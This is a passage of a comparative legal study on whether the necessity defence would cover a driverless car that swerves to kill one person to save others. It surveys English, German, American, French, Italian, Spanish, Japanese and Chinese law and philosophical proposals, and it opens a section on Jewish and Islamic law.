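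The first judge allowed the operation because he thought it withdrew Mary's blood supply, as a doctor may withdraw artificial feeding. The Court of Appeal rejected that description in *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), because clamping and cutting an artery is a positive act. The judges still allowed the operation, each with a different emphasis. Lord Justice Ward compared it to self-defence. He said that Mary was killing Jodie, though Mary was blameless, and that it is lawful to kill a six-year-old who is shooting people in a playground, even though the child is too young to commit a crime. Lord Justice Robert Walker stressed that the doctors owed duties to both patients and that their purpose was to save life.

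Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity itself. He took three requirements from the Victorian judge Sir James Stephen: the act must be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, it must go no further than is reasonably necessary, and the harm it does must not be disproportionate to the harm it avoids. He said the lifeboat case did not settle the matter, because Mary was "self-designated for a very early death" and so nobody had to select a victim. He discussed the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster, in which a young man froze on a rope ladder and blocked the escape of the people below, who eventually pushed him off. He added his own example of a pilotless aircraft running out of fuel and heading for a town. He thought the same reasoning would apply if somebody brought it down on waste ground, because the people on board were going to die anyway.

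The German Federal Constitutional Court rejected that reasoning for hijacked aircraft in 2006. The facts differ slightly, since a pilotless aircraft is more predictable than one whose hijackers may change their minds. But the German judges protected a short remaining life as fully as a long one, while Brooke treated Mary's short life expectancy as a reason the court did not have to choose between the twins.

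Ward tried to keep the exception narrow. It applies when X can be saved only by causing Y's death, Y's continued existence will soon kill X, and Y could never survive independently. On the country road, the walker is not endangering the two people in the lane and will be unhurt if the car brakes, so a driver who swerved could not rely on the twins' case. In 2013, English judges refused to extend that case even to a doctor who ends the life of a paralysed patient at the patient's request.

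*The greater good*, a study of how the judges used necessity, criticises them for making the preservation of life their guiding principle. It argues that the defence should rest on constitutional principles such as human rights and democracy, because judges who create exceptions to the criminal law may encroach on parliament's role. Brooke was aware of this problem and said that guidance from parliament would be very helpful. He was reassured that such operations are rare and that doctors nearly always have time to ask a court first. A rule for thousands of cars would lack the safeguard of rarity.

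### When the charge is not murder

An English prosecutor might not charge the driver on the country road with murder, which requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury. If the driver did not want to hurt anyone, a jury can still find that intention, but only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the driver knew it. The swerving car has a 90% chance of hitting the walker and a 45% chance of killing them, which is probably too low to count as virtually certain. *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025), by the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, lists lesser offences that would fit better, including causing death by dangerous driving and by careless driving.

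For those offences a driver can plead duress of circumstances, a form of necessity that the courts developed largely in driving cases. The Court of Appeal described several in the twins' case. One man had driven along a pavement to escape a gang threatening to kill him. Another had driven while disqualified because his wife threatened suicide unless he took his stepson to work. The jury decides whether the defendant had good reason to fear death or serious injury, and whether a sober person of reasonable firmness would have done the same. The response must also be reasonable and proportionate. Some judgments extend the defence to a driver who protects any other person, while a later one refers only to people for whom the driver is responsible.

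A driver who is practically sure to kill the walker therefore has no defence, but one who has about a 50% chance of killing the walker may have one. The law has not settled whether saving two strangers is a proportionate reason to impose that risk on a third. German lawyers compare degrees of danger within section 34 itself, whereas in England the degree of danger matters because it affects which offence is charged.

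The law on murder may also change. In 2006 the Law Commission recommended making duress a full defence to murder, but Parliament has not acted on the recommendation. The Commission is now reviewing homicide law again. According to its *Law of homicide* (2026), the review will cover the offences first, with a consultation due to run from 17 June to 30 September 2026, and then the defences.

### Canada and India

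Canada's Supreme Court treated necessity as an excuse in *Perka* (1984), a case about cannabis smugglers whose ship had to shelter off Vancouver Island. Justice Bertha Wilson argued in a separate opinion that necessity can also justify an act if it fulfils a legal duty. But she warned against simply adding up the lives saved and lost, and could not see how a court could ever declare a killing rightful. In the twins' case, the English judges drew on her opinion, although Brooke acknowledged that she had not meant it to apply to killing.

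In *Latimer* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a father who had killed his severely disabled daughter to end her pain. The defence of necessity required an imminent danger, no reasonable legal alternative, and proportion between the harm done and the harm avoided. The father failed on all three. The harm avoided had only to be comparable to the harm done, whereas German law requires it to be substantially greater. But the judges found it hard to imagine a killing that would meet even this lower standard, and they did not decide whether necessity could ever be a defence to killing.

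India's criminal code contains an example that closely resembles the country road. It dates from 1860 and is now in section 19 of the code that took effect in July 2024. The captain of a vessel suddenly finds, through no fault of his own, that he cannot stop before running down a boat with twenty or thirty passengers. If he changes course, he risks running down a second boat with two people on board, though he may clear it. He commits no offence if he turns in good faith, without intending to hit the second boat, and the danger he wanted to avoid was serious enough to excuse the risk.

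The example would make little sense if the number of passengers were irrelevant. It also allows the captain to endanger people who were safe until he turned. It gives less support for causing a near-certain death, because the captain might miss the second boat, whereas the driver on the country road has only a one-in-ten chance of missing the walker. A driver who took the bend too fast is also at fault in a way that the captain is not.

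### Counting lives in American criminal law

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a draft for states to adopt or adapt. Section 3.02, "choice of evils", justifies conduct that a person believes is necessary to avoid harm to themselves or somebody else. The harm avoided must be greater than the harm that the offence is meant to prevent. The defence is unavailable if the legislature has already dealt with the situation or plainly meant to exclude the defence. A court considers the defendant's belief when deciding whether the act was necessary, but the defendant does not decide which harm is greater.

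The section does not mention numbers of lives, but the Institute's commentary discusses them using the example of a man who breaches a dike to save a town, knowing that the water will drown the people in a farmhouse. The commentary argues that the law of homicide exists to protect life and that, because each life has equal value, saving more lives than he takes should justify the act. German lawyers also hold that lives have equal value, but they conclude that two lives cannot outweigh one. The commentary gives the family in the farmhouse no special protection, although they were as uninvolved as the walker. It does suggest that the choice of whom to save must not be unfair, a condition that the men who picked the weakest person in their boat might not have met.

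A driver who swerves on the country road has a reasonable defence under this section. But if the driver's negligence created the emergency, the defence is unavailable for any offence that requires only negligence. A driver who took the blind bend too fast can therefore be convicted of negligent homicide, even if swerving was the best remaining option.

State legislatures have changed the model considerably.

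| Statute | Main test | If the charge is a killing |
|---|---|---|
| New York Penal Law, section 35.05 | Avoiding the injury must clearly outweigh obeying the law, by ordinary standards of intelligence and morality, and the defendant must not be at fault for the situation | No exclusion |
| Kentucky Revised Statutes, section 503.030 | The injury avoided must be greater than the one the offence is meant to prevent | Unavailable for intentional homicide |
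| Missouri Revised Statutes, section 563.026 | Similar to New York, but without the word "clearly" | Unavailable for murder and for any class A felony |
| Wisconsin Statutes, section 939.47 | Natural physical forces must lead the person reasonably to believe that the act is the only way to prevent a public disaster, death or great bodily harm | Reduces first-degree intentional homicide to second-degree |

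New York's statute is the most favourable to a driver who swerves, but killing one person to save two may not "clearly" be the better outcome. A jury would probably find the decision easier if the swerve saved thirty. Kentucky seems to forbid the swerve, but its code defines intention as a conscious objective. Because the driver does not aim to kill the walker, the driver could argue that the homicide was not intentional and that the exclusion does not apply. That argument fails in Wisconsin if the driver knew that death was practically certain, because the state treats such knowledge as intent. A Wisconsin driver would also have to persuade the court that a car's momentum is a natural physical force. Missouri excludes murder from the defence but not manslaughter, so the charge may determine whether the driver has a defence, as in England.

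### Why civil courts may matter more

American prosecutors rarely charge a company over a crash. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the backup driver but not Uber, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. A civil claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, and damages can be large. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system.

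Human drivers who make a bad choice in a crisis can often rely on the sudden emergency doctrine. It protects someone who faces an unexpected danger they did not cause and acts as a reasonably careful person might, even if another choice would have turned out better. In a 1941 New York case, a taxi driver jumped out of his moving cab to escape an armed robber, and the cab ran onto the pavement and injured a mother and her two children. The court held that he had not been negligent. Some states no longer give juries a separate instruction on the doctrine, because juries already consider any emergency when deciding whether someone took reasonable care.

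The doctrine makes allowance for people who have no time to think, so it is much less useful to engineers who had months to decide what the car should do. They can still point out that no software could have stopped the car in 20 metres.

A family could also sue, claiming that the car's design was defective. Under a test the American Law Institute published in 1998, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. Many states use some version of this test. In California, a claimant can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Both bystanders and buyers can sue, so the manufacturer may face a claim whichever way the car goes.

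If the car brakes and kills the two people in the lane, their families can propose swerving as the alternative design, and if it swerves, the walker's family can propose braking. The Institute's commentary requires courts to consider the product's overall safety, so an alternative that would have saved the claimant is not enough if it would have introduced equal or greater dangers for others. A court that follows this approach has to add up risks to different people. On the figures for the country road, this favours swerving, with 0.45 expected deaths against 0.64 for braking.

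The manufacturer can answer that the rule has to work across all the times the car uses it, including when the car is mistaken. Suppose the perception software sometimes mistakes a drifting plastic sheet for two people. If nobody is in the lane, braking kills no one, but swerving still has a 0.45 chance of killing the walker. Once such false alarms make up more than about 30% of these emergencies, braking causes fewer deaths overall, because 0.64 × 0.7 is slightly less than 0.45. A manufacturer could put this argument to a jury if it had good test data, which the claimant's lawyer would ask to see.

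Juries in different cases may still impose conflicting demands on a manufacturer. In *Dawson v. Chrysler* (1980), a police officer's car slid sideways into a steel pole, and the officer argued that a more rigid frame would have protected him. Chrysler replied that a rigid frame would make most other crashes worse. The officer won, and the appeal court upheld the verdict, but it remarked that another jury might hold Chrysler liable for making a frame too rigid. A crash rule creates the same problem, and it is harder to resolve because the people the rule protects and the people it endangers are strangers to each other.

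Juries may also react badly to records showing that engineers worked out whom to hit. In 1981 a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford after evidence that managers knew of cheap ways to protect the Pinto's fuel tank and did not use them. The cases are not equivalent, because Ford sacrificed lives to save money, whereas a crash rule compares lives with other lives. Still, braking in lane is easier to defend to a jury, because most people expect a careful driver to do it and it does not endanger anyone who was previously safe. Civil liability could therefore lead American manufacturers to adopt the behaviour that German law requires, even in states whose criminal law might permit the swerve.

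Programming a company's cars to minimise compensation would produce a different and worse result. Damages for a death usually depend partly on what the victim would have earned, so a car that could tell a surgeon from a cleaner would protect the surgeon over the cleaner.

### From the courtroom to the program

The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio has tried to draw guidance for programmers from the doctrine of necessity. He argues that philosophers and the public disagree about crashes, while courts have had to find workable answers to similar problems. The doctrine could not cover a decision that an engineer makes calmly in advance if it only excused people who act under overwhelming pressure, but the surgeons in the twins' case acted after careful deliberation. He therefore concludes that the law might, in rare circumstances, allow a program that kills.

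This step in the argument is sound. Brooke said expressly that the doctrine depends on necessity rather than emergency, and the American example of the dike does not require a panicked decision either. But Santoni de Sio puts more weight on the distinction between justification and excuse than the English judges did. Brooke and Walker both thought it mattered little.

Santoni de Sio then rejects a program that simply minimises deaths. He argues that the value of different lives may have no common measure, and that even if it has one, nobody can reliably predict the long-term effects of letting people break the rule against killing. He also objects that each person has a right not to be killed, an objection that better sensors would not remove. He borrows the legal scholar George Christie's argument that if turning the trolley were justified, the family of the person on the other track could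 not lawfully stop it. Santoni de Sio concludes that a car must not systematically hit people who would have been safe but for its decision.

Santoni de Sio's account fairly describes how English and Canadian courts treat deliberate killing, but it goes too far as a description of Anglo-American law in general. Santoni de Sio acknowledges the American choice-of-evils defence but sets aside its use for killing as unpopular among lawyers, even though New York's statute contains no exception for homicide. The argument about a common measure is also hard to reconcile with product liability, where courts routinely add up dangers to different people.

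He would let a car damage property to save a life, which every legal system discussed so far would accept. He would not let it aim at jaywalkers or cyclists without helmets, because a victim's carelessness can reduce compensation but does not give anyone permission to kill. He also wants cars to hit another vehicle rather than a pedestrian or cyclist, arguing that drivers owe a special duty of care to people outside cars. This proposal is less convincing, because the English cases he relies on divide financial responsibility after an accident, and a passenger in an oncoming car may be just as uninvolved as someone walking on a footpath.

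He also argues that a public authority should decide on such programs, partly because a court had authorised the twins' operation. However, the judges in that case did not make court approval a general condition of the defence. The democratic argument for his proposal is stronger, since a manufacturer should not settle a disputed question of life and death for everyone on the road.

Geoff Keeling, another philosopher, objects that Santoni de Sio has not escaped the moral disagreement he started with. The fact that a legal doctrine rests on the right to life will not persuade someone who believes that cars should save as many people as possible. Keeling is right that a court's ruling cannot prove a moral theory wrong, but his objection matters less to a manufacturer who wants to know what is lawful.

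Keeling proposes a narrower rule that people with different moral views could accept. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. If only one available outcome is Pareto efficient, the car may bring it about. For example, a driverless car might meet a speeding car on a blind bend. Braking would kill both its passenger and the other driver, while leaving the road would kill only its passenger. Keeling would let it leave the road, because this would save the other driver and leave the passenger no worse off. He thinks the same principle explains the English cases. Mary would die whatever the surgeons did, so operating led to the only efficient outcome. In the lifeboat case, several outcomes were efficient, because each possible victim would have preferred somebody else to die.

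Keeling's principle does not justify the operation in the twins' case because, strictly speaking, the operation left Mary worse off. She would have lived for some months without it, and both Ward and Brooke held that it was not in her best interests. Keeling also attributes to Brooke a set of conditions, including official permission, that Santoni de Sio had drawn from the facts. Brooke's own requirements were the three he took from Stephen.

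In a crash, a person killed by one manoeuvre may have lived only a second longer under the other, so the first problem largely disappears. Uncertainty is a harder problem. Suppose that braking on the blind bend gives each person a 90% chance of dying, while leaving the road gives the passenger a 95% chance and the other driver a 5% chance. Leaving the road reduces expected deaths from 1.8 to 1.0 but makes the passenger slightly worse off, so Keeling's rule no longer says that the car may do it. A manufacturer could ignore differences of up to five percentage points, but it would then impose a small extra risk on one person for the benefit of another, which the rule was supposed to avoid. The rule doesn't settle the country road case, because braking is better for the walker and swerving is better for the two people in the lane.

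## How do the codes of France, Italy, Spain, Japan and China treat necessity?

The penal codes of France, Italy, Spain, Japan and China each deal with necessity in a single short article. None of these articles excludes killing, and all of them cover a person who acts to save a stranger. They differ mainly in how much harm a person may cause relative to the harm averted. German law requires the interest saved to substantially outweigh the one harmed, but Spain and Japan require only that the harm caused not exceed the harm averted. A driver there who kills one person to save three may therefore succeed with a necessity defence even if courts refuse to add lives together.

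This section uses the same case for all five countries. A driver is travelling at a sensible speed when three pedestrians appear in the road, too close for him to stop. He is not in danger himself, but he steers onto the footpath and kills someone walking there, as he knew he would.

### The wording of the five articles

Article 122-7 of France's Penal Code took effect with the new code in 1994. In the English version printed in the University of Nottingham's *Necessity*, a person who faces a present or imminent danger to themselves, somebody else or property is not criminally liable for an act necessary to protect whoever or whatever is in danger, unless "the means used are disproportionate to the seriousness of the threat". The article excludes no profession and has no condition about who caused the danger.

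Article 54 of Italy's *Codice Penale* (2022), which dates from 1930, is narrower. It applies only when there is a danger of serious harm to a person, so it does not cover someone who only wants to save property. The defendant must have been forced to act by the need to save themselves or others. They must not have caused the danger voluntarily or had another way to avoid it, and the act must be proportionate to the danger. Anyone with a particular legal duty to face danger cannot use the defence.

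Article 20.5 of Spain's Penal Code, BOE's *Ley Orgánica 10/1995, de 23 de noviembre, del Código Penal* (1995), exempts from criminal liability a person who harms someone else's legal interest, or breaches a duty, to avert harm to themselves or another. The harm caused must be no greater than the harm they are trying to avoid. They must not have provoked the situation intentionally, and the person in need must not have an occupation or office that obliges them to sacrifice themselves. Spain's nineteenth-century codes covered only damage to property and required the harm averted to be greater than the harm caused. The defence has extended to equal harms since 1944.

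Japan's necessity rule is article 37 of the Penal Code of 1907. In the government's English version (Japanese Law Translation, *Penal Code*, 1907), it applies to an act that a person "was compelled to take" to avert a present danger to anyone's life, body, liberty or property. The act is not punishable if the harm it produces "does not exceed the harm to be averted". If the harm is greater, a court may reduce or waive the punishment. A second paragraph excludes people under a "special professional obligation" from the rule.

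Article 21 of China's Criminal Law, *中华人民共和国刑法* (1979), as revised in 1997, allows a necessity defence for acts that protect the state, the public interest, or the personal, property and other rights of individuals. The danger must already be occurring, and the person must have had no alternative. The person is liable if the act exceeds the necessary limits and causes undue harm, but the court must then reduce or waive the punishment. The article does not require a direct comparison between the harm caused and the harm avoided. People with special responsibilities in their post or profession cannot use the defence to save themselves, but they can use it to save others.

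| | May the harm caused equal the harm averted? | May a person save strangers? | Does a professional duty exclude the defence? | Lawful or only excused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Probably, since the means only have to avoid being disproportionate | Yes | Not in the text | Lawful on the usual view |
| Italy | Yes, for most scholars, under a test of proportion | Yes | Yes | Lawful on the usual view, excused for a minority |
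| Spain | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the person in need must sacrifice themselves | Disputed when the harms are equal |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lawful on the prevailing view |
| China | No, on the prevailing view | Yes | Only when the person saves themselves | Lawful within the limits; many scholars add an unwritten excuse |

The professional exclusions are aimed at people such as sailors and police officers who might save themselves at the expense of those they are supposed to protect. They would not affect the driver in the example, who was saving others. An ordinary motorist, or even a taxi driver, must drive carefully but is not required to die for other people.

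### Equal harm or greater harm

German courts refuse to add lives together. Under that approach, a driver who kills one person to save three fails a test that requires the harm averted to be greater than the harm caused, but passes a test that also accepts equal harm. The outcome therefore depends on both the test and whether the court adds lives together.

| What the driver does | Greater-harm test, lives not counted | Greater-harm test, lives counted | Equal-harm test, lives not counted | Equal-harm test, lives counted |
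|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills one to save three | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Kills one to save one | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Kills three to save one | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The bottom row shows a problem with combining the Spanish or Japanese test with a ban on weighing lives. If numbers never matter, the driver may also steer into three people to save one, which almost nobody would accept. To avoid this result, a lawyer has to count lives after all or find some other limit on the defence.

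The organ transplant raises a similar problem, because a surgeon who kills a healthy man to save even one patient causes no greater harm than he averts. Tuñón Corti (2024), who treats the comparison of harms as central to the Spanish defence, tests it against a transplant case. Spanish lawyers have some room to exclude such cases because the code compares one *mal* (a harm or evil) with another, and the word can cover the wrong of using a person for his organs as well as his death. If so, it could also cover the wrong of moving a danger onto a walker who was safe, and the driver's defence might fail even in Spain.

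The proportionality test in France and Italy is more flexible than either column of the table because it lets a court consider how likely each harm was. If the swerve had created a one-in-ten chance of killing the walker and braking would almost certainly have killed the three people, a French or Italian judge could call the swerve proportionate without deciding how to weigh three lives against one.

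### France, Italy and Spain

French courts accepted necessity long before the code mentioned it. Veillon (2014), in *Les juristes et le vol de nécessité*, describes it as the situation of a person who commits an offence because of a grave and imminent danger, for instance to save a life. Necessity became famous through a theft case in 1898, when a court at Château-Thierry acquitted Louise Ménard, a destitute mother who had taken a loaf from a baker. Later defendants included a father who built a shelter for his family without a permit, and protesters who destroyed genetically modified crops. The protesters usually lost.

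In 1958 the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, considered the case of a motorist named Lesage, whose wife and child had fallen from the car onto the road. He swerved to avoid them and hit another vehicle. The court was willing to recognise necessity, but not for a driver whose own earlier fault had created the emergency. Article 122-7 does not state this condition, but French lawyers still apply it. A driver who took a blind bend too fast would have to overcome it before a judge considered how many lives he saved.

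Lesage was not accused of deliberately killing anyone, and no leading French decision concerns a person who was. Scholars have traditionally argued that when two interests are of equal worth, society has no reason to prefer one to the other and so no reason to punish. This is a weaker claim than that the killing was right. French textbooks nevertheless group necessity with self-defence among the *faits justificatifs*, which Objectif Barreau (2021), a course for French bar candidates, treats as justifications. On that classification, the driver acts lawfully in killing one walker to save three.

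Italian lawyers disagree over whether two words in article 54 make necessity a justification or an excuse. The article requires that a person be "forced" to act, which sounds like an excuse for someone under unbearable pressure. But it also covers acting to save "others", and unlike the German excuse, it does not require them to be relatives or friends. A driver feels less pressure to save three strangers than to save his own children, yet article 54 treats the two cases alike. Most Italian lawyers therefore read it as a justification. The Italian study *Lo stato di necessita scusante* develops the reading of it as an excuse, element by element.

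Italian courts describe necessity as a justification, at least in less extreme cases. Massaro, discussing a 2024 judgment of the Court of Cassation, calls the defence a *scriminante*, the Italian term for a ground that makes an act lawful. The case concerned a woman who had fled Nigeria at barely eighteen and later committed drug offences as a victim of human trafficking. The court held that article 54 could apply if her vulnerability and subjection kept her from escaping the danger by going to the authorities. The judgment supports a broad view of what counts as being forced, but it does not settle whether one person may kill another out of necessity.

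Italian scholars mostly accept that equal harm can be proportionate, and their standard example is the shipwrecked men and their plank. Compared with those men, the driver in this section has a stronger case on the numbers but a weaker one on the pressure he faced. He might also lose the defence if he had been speeding, because courts tend to treat a danger that someone caused through carelessness as "voluntarily caused". Some scholars would limit that phrase to danger created on purpose.

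The walker's family could still receive a payment after an acquittal. Article 2045 of the Italian Civil Code, quoted in *Stato di necessità*, gives the injured party an indemnity, which the judge sets at a fair amount. Someone who injures an attacker in self-defence owes no indemnity. The rules differ because the victim of necessity, unlike the attacker, has done nothing wrong, even if the person who caused the harm has done nothing wrong either.

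Spanish scholars disagree more about why the driver should go free than about whether they should. On one traditional view, article 20.5 makes an act lawful if it averts a greater harm than it causes, and merely excuses the person if the two harms are equal. Scholars who hold this view would call the swerve lawful if they count lives, and excused if they refuse to count them. Others treat every act that satisfies the article as lawful. A stricter group says that a person who shifts danger onto someone uninvolved acts lawfully only if the harm they cause is considerably smaller than the harm they avert. This group considers the swerve unlawful, but the article's wording still allows them to spare the driver punishment.

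Spain also has an unusual rule on compensation. Article 118 of its code makes the people whom the act protected directly liable, in proportion to the harm they avoided. The three pedestrians, or their insurers, might therefore have to compensate the walker's family.

### Japan: equal harm is enough

*论紧急避险的性质* (Liu Mingxiang, 1997), a comparison of theories of necessity, reports that the prevailing Japanese view treats necessity under article 37 as a justification. Supporters point out that the article covers danger to any other person and to property. People are unlikely to lose their self-control over danger to a stranger's property, so the defence can hardly depend on psychological pressure. On this view, the driver who kills one person to save three acts lawfully, and so does the shipwrecked man who pushes another off the plank.

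Critics of the prevailing view argue that people ordinarily have to bear their own misfortune, such as a fire or a runaway car in their path, instead of passing it to a neighbour. Japanese lawyers describe necessity as a conflict of right against right, whereas in self-defence the attacker is in the wrong. Calling the swerve lawful would also take away the walker's right to resist it.

This has led to several compromises. Some scholars treat necessity as a justification when the harm averted is greater and as an excuse when the harms are equal. Others would make an exception only for killing. The jurist Makino Eiichi held that necessity was both a justification and an excuse, which invited the objection that a lawful act needs no excuse. Liu also describes a theory under which a person who saves the greater interest acts lawfully, while the law tolerates someone who saves an equal one. The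 victim of a tolerated act has no duty to put up with it and may fight back. Critics object that an act is either lawful or unlawful, and Liu finds some merit in this objection.

The theory of toleration fits the plank case rather well, because neither sailor has a better claim to the plank and a court can leave them to struggle without approving of the winner. It fits the footpath case less well, because the freedom to resist does not mean much to a walker who cannot fight a car.

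Nagai's doctoral thesis at Waseda University, *緊急行為としての緊急避難*, examines these theories alongside the trolley and transplant cases and some smaller intrusions. In the umbrella case, a person in expensive clothes is caught in the rain and snatches an umbrella from someone dressed cheaply. Comparing the damage to the two sets of clothes would justify the theft, but few people think it should, so even defenders of article 37 need a further limit. One candidate is the requirement that the person "was compelled" to act. A court could say that nobody is compelled to take an umbrella, or a kidney, however favourable the balance of harms. But the more a court relies on that phrase to protect uninvolved people, the closer it comes to German law, and it would then have to explain why the walker deserves less protection than the organ donor.

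Japanese courts have rarely had to choose between these theories. The best-known modern case about a killing came from Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground. Its leader told a follower that he would die unless he killed another man, and the follower strangled the man. In 1996 the Tokyo District Court found that the follower had been in present danger of losing his liberty, but not yet his life, so it did not have to weigh one life against another. Because the killing did more harm than it averted, the court used its power to reduce the punishment and gave him a suspended sentence.

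In more ordinary cases, involving driving, the results have varied with the driver's conduct. In 1970 the Osaka High Court accepted a plea of necessity from a driver who moved aside to escape an oncoming car and injured a motorcyclist. In 1924 Japan's highest court rejected the plea of a motorist who swerved to avoid a boy and killed someone else, because his own careless driving had created the danger. Article 37 contains no condition about fault, so Japanese judges added one, much as the French judges did in Lesage's case.

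### China: the dispute over counting

In China, the prevailing reading of article 21 is stricter than its wording. According to Ma Rongchun and Zhou Jianda (2011), in *紧急避险权益对等肯定论*, most scholars require the harm caused to be smaller than the harm averted, because they fear that people would otherwise kill more often to save themselves. A second group also asks whether the person caused more harm than was needed to remove the danger. A third accepts equal harm in exceptional cases. Ma and Zhou themselves defend allowing equal harm, which would clear the driver without any need to count lives.

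If the greater-harm test applies, the outcome depends on whether three lives are a greater interest than one. Cai Mengjian's (2022) study of crash dilemmas, *碰撞困境中自动驾驶的刑事正当化理论剖析*, sorts Chinese scholars into three camps. The first, represented by a textbook that Ma Kechang edited, holds that nobody may compare lives and that necessity can never cover killing. The second includes Wang Zhengxun, who argues that the law cannot control the instinct to survive and that allowing such killings best serves society. The third, represented by Zhang Mingkai, decides case by case, so a killing may be lawful or only excused.

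Wang Zhengxun's two reasons support different conclusions. The instinct to survive explains why a court might spare the man on the plank, but not why it should approve of what he did, and it doesn't apply to a driver who was not in danger. The benefit to society supports a defence for the driver if more people survive, but not for one shipwrecked man who kills another, since one person dies either way.

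The criminal lawyer Wang Gang is the best-known opponent of weighing lives by number, which he rejected entirely in a 2016 article. His argument rests on social solidarity, which Chu Chencheng explains in *自动汽车程序设计中解决“电车难题”的刑法正当性* by asking people to imagine changing places. Anyone may one day need to wreck a stranger's car to stay alive, so people can accept a duty to give up lesser things for one another because the same duty protects them. In *法外空間及其範圍*, Wang Gang maintains that a killing goes beyond anything solidarity can demand and is therefore unlawful. He also rejects the suggestion that such cases fall into a "lawless space" where an act is neither lawful nor unlawful.

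The argument about changing places can also be used against Wang Gang. Someone who does not know which of the four pedestrians they will be has a three-in-four chance of standing in the road, and so has reason to want the driver to swerve. But that calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to be in each position. A person who always keeps to the footpath gains little from a rule that sends cars onto it. Wang Gang's side can also argue that people accept small sacrifices because they live to benefit when their turn comes, whereas a person who dies cannot benefit later.

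Chen Xuan, in *生命冲突、紧急避险与责任阻却*, reaches a similar result from the Chinese constitution. Chen argues that its clauses on human rights, equality before the law and dignity rule out comparing lives by quality or number, but that a person who caused the emergency deserves less protection. Killing that person can therefore be lawful, while killing an uninvolved person can at most be excused.

Cai applies the same distinction to the road. A school bus carrying forty pupils meets a sudden obstacle and can save them only by mounting the pavement and killing one pedestrian. Cai holds that the killing is unlawful and that the law could at most excuse it. If the pedestrian had put the obstacle there, killing him could be lawful. Cai also considers a choice between hitting five people who caused the danger and hitting one who did not. The one has no duty to bear a danger that the five created, so their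 larger number does not justify hitting the one. If the three pedestrians in the present example had run into the road against a red light, this would count heavily against the swerve.

Cai's rule is harsh when nobody is to blame. He extends the duty to bear the danger to people who caused the emergency without breaking a traffic rule. A child who wanders into the road might be one of them, although few people would say that the child deserves less protection than an adult on the pavement.

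Some scholars still support counting lives. *自动驾驶“电车难题”的刑法规制路径*, an article on automated driving, questions the prevailing view that lives cannot be weighed. It proposes a modified utilitarianism that gives life the highest value in general but allows lives to be compared in special cases, under certain conditions. In *生命選擇案件中的康德悖論及其解決思路*, Sun Lihong draws on Hegel to argue that citizens may have a duty to sacrifice themselves in an extreme emergency. Sun concludes that the state may shoot down a full passenger aircraft that terrorists are using as a weapon, a conclusion the German Federal Constitutional Court rejected in 2006.

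Chen and Liu (2025), in *Innovation and Balance of Legal Regulation and Ethical Governance in Autonomous Driving*, take the strict side, citing Wang Gang and the German judges to argue that no ground permits a trade-off between lives. China's guidelines for automated driving do not settle the dispute for human drivers. Scholars still debate two vague phrases, "necessary limits" and "undue harm", and a court could adopt either side without contradicting the text.

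### The driver who kills one to save three

If the driver was not at fault and had no other way to save the three pedestrians, the five codes give roughly these results.

| Country | Probable result for the driver | What the result rests on |
|---|---|---|
| France | No criminal liability | The wording of article 122-7; no leading decision on deliberate killing |
| Italy | No criminal liability, but an indemnity for the family | Article 54 and the majority of scholars |
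| Spain | No criminal liability, with disagreement about whether the act was lawful | The "no greater" test; scholarship on whether it is a justification |
| Japan | Lawful | Article 37 and the prevailing theory |
| China | Unlawful, with punishment reduced or waived | Scholarship on the limits in article 21 |

The Spanish and Japanese results have the firmest basis because the legislatures themselves chose an equal-harm test. Even there, a judge could hold that moving the danger to a safe person makes the harm greater, or that nothing compelled the driver to do it. No leading judgment in any of the five countries decides whether a driver may deliberately kill an uninvolved person to save several others.

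The difference between China and the other four may also be smaller in practice than in theory. A Chinese court that finds necessity but thinks the driver went too far must reduce the sentence and can waive it, which would be considerable leniency for a deliberate killing. Scholars who hold that necessity never covers killing would deny him this leniency, leaving only an unwritten excuse.

The law is more certain on slightly different facts. If the driver had saved the three by wrecking a parked car, he would escape criminal liability in all five countries. If he had caused the emergency by driving carelessly, the French and Japanese precedents would count against him, and an Italian court would probably also hold his carelessness against him. Spain is more lenient, because article 20.5 denies the defence only to a person who provoked the situation intentionally. A careless driver there could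 rely on necessity for the swerve, though a prosecutor might still charge him with negligence for the driving that led to it.

In China the cause of the emergency also determines who pays. Under article 182 of the Civil Code, in force since 2021, the person who caused the danger is liable for harm done out of necessity. If the three pedestrians ran out against a red light, the walker's family could claim from them. If a natural event such as a rockfall caused the danger, the driver is not liable but may give appropriate compensation. A driver who took improper measures or exceeded the necessary limits bears an appropriate share of the liability, so the parties could still dispute the counting of lives in a civil case even if prosecutors never brought a charge.

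## What do Jewish and Islamic law say about sacrificing one for many?

Jewish and Islamic law both forbid killing an innocent person to survive, and most authorities in both traditions hold that saving more people does not change this. Jurists developed the rule through cases about sieges, sinking ships and, in the twentieth century, an arrow in flight. Israel and the United Arab Emirates have modern penal codes with their own necessity defences, so the law a judge applies there to a swerving car may differ from a religious ruling.

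### One life against another

In Jewish law, saving a life overrides almost every commandment, including Sabbath restrictions. The prohibition on murder is one of three exceptions. In a case from the Talmud, a local ruler ordered a man to kill somebody or die himself. A rabbi told the man to accept death, asking who could say that his blood was redder than the other man's. He had no reason to think his own life was worth more, so he could not justify the killing. The Mishnah, the older legal collection on which the Talmud comments, applies a similar principle to childbirth. If labour endangers the mother, those attending her may destroy the fetus, but once most of the baby has emerged nobody may harm it, because one life is not set aside for another.

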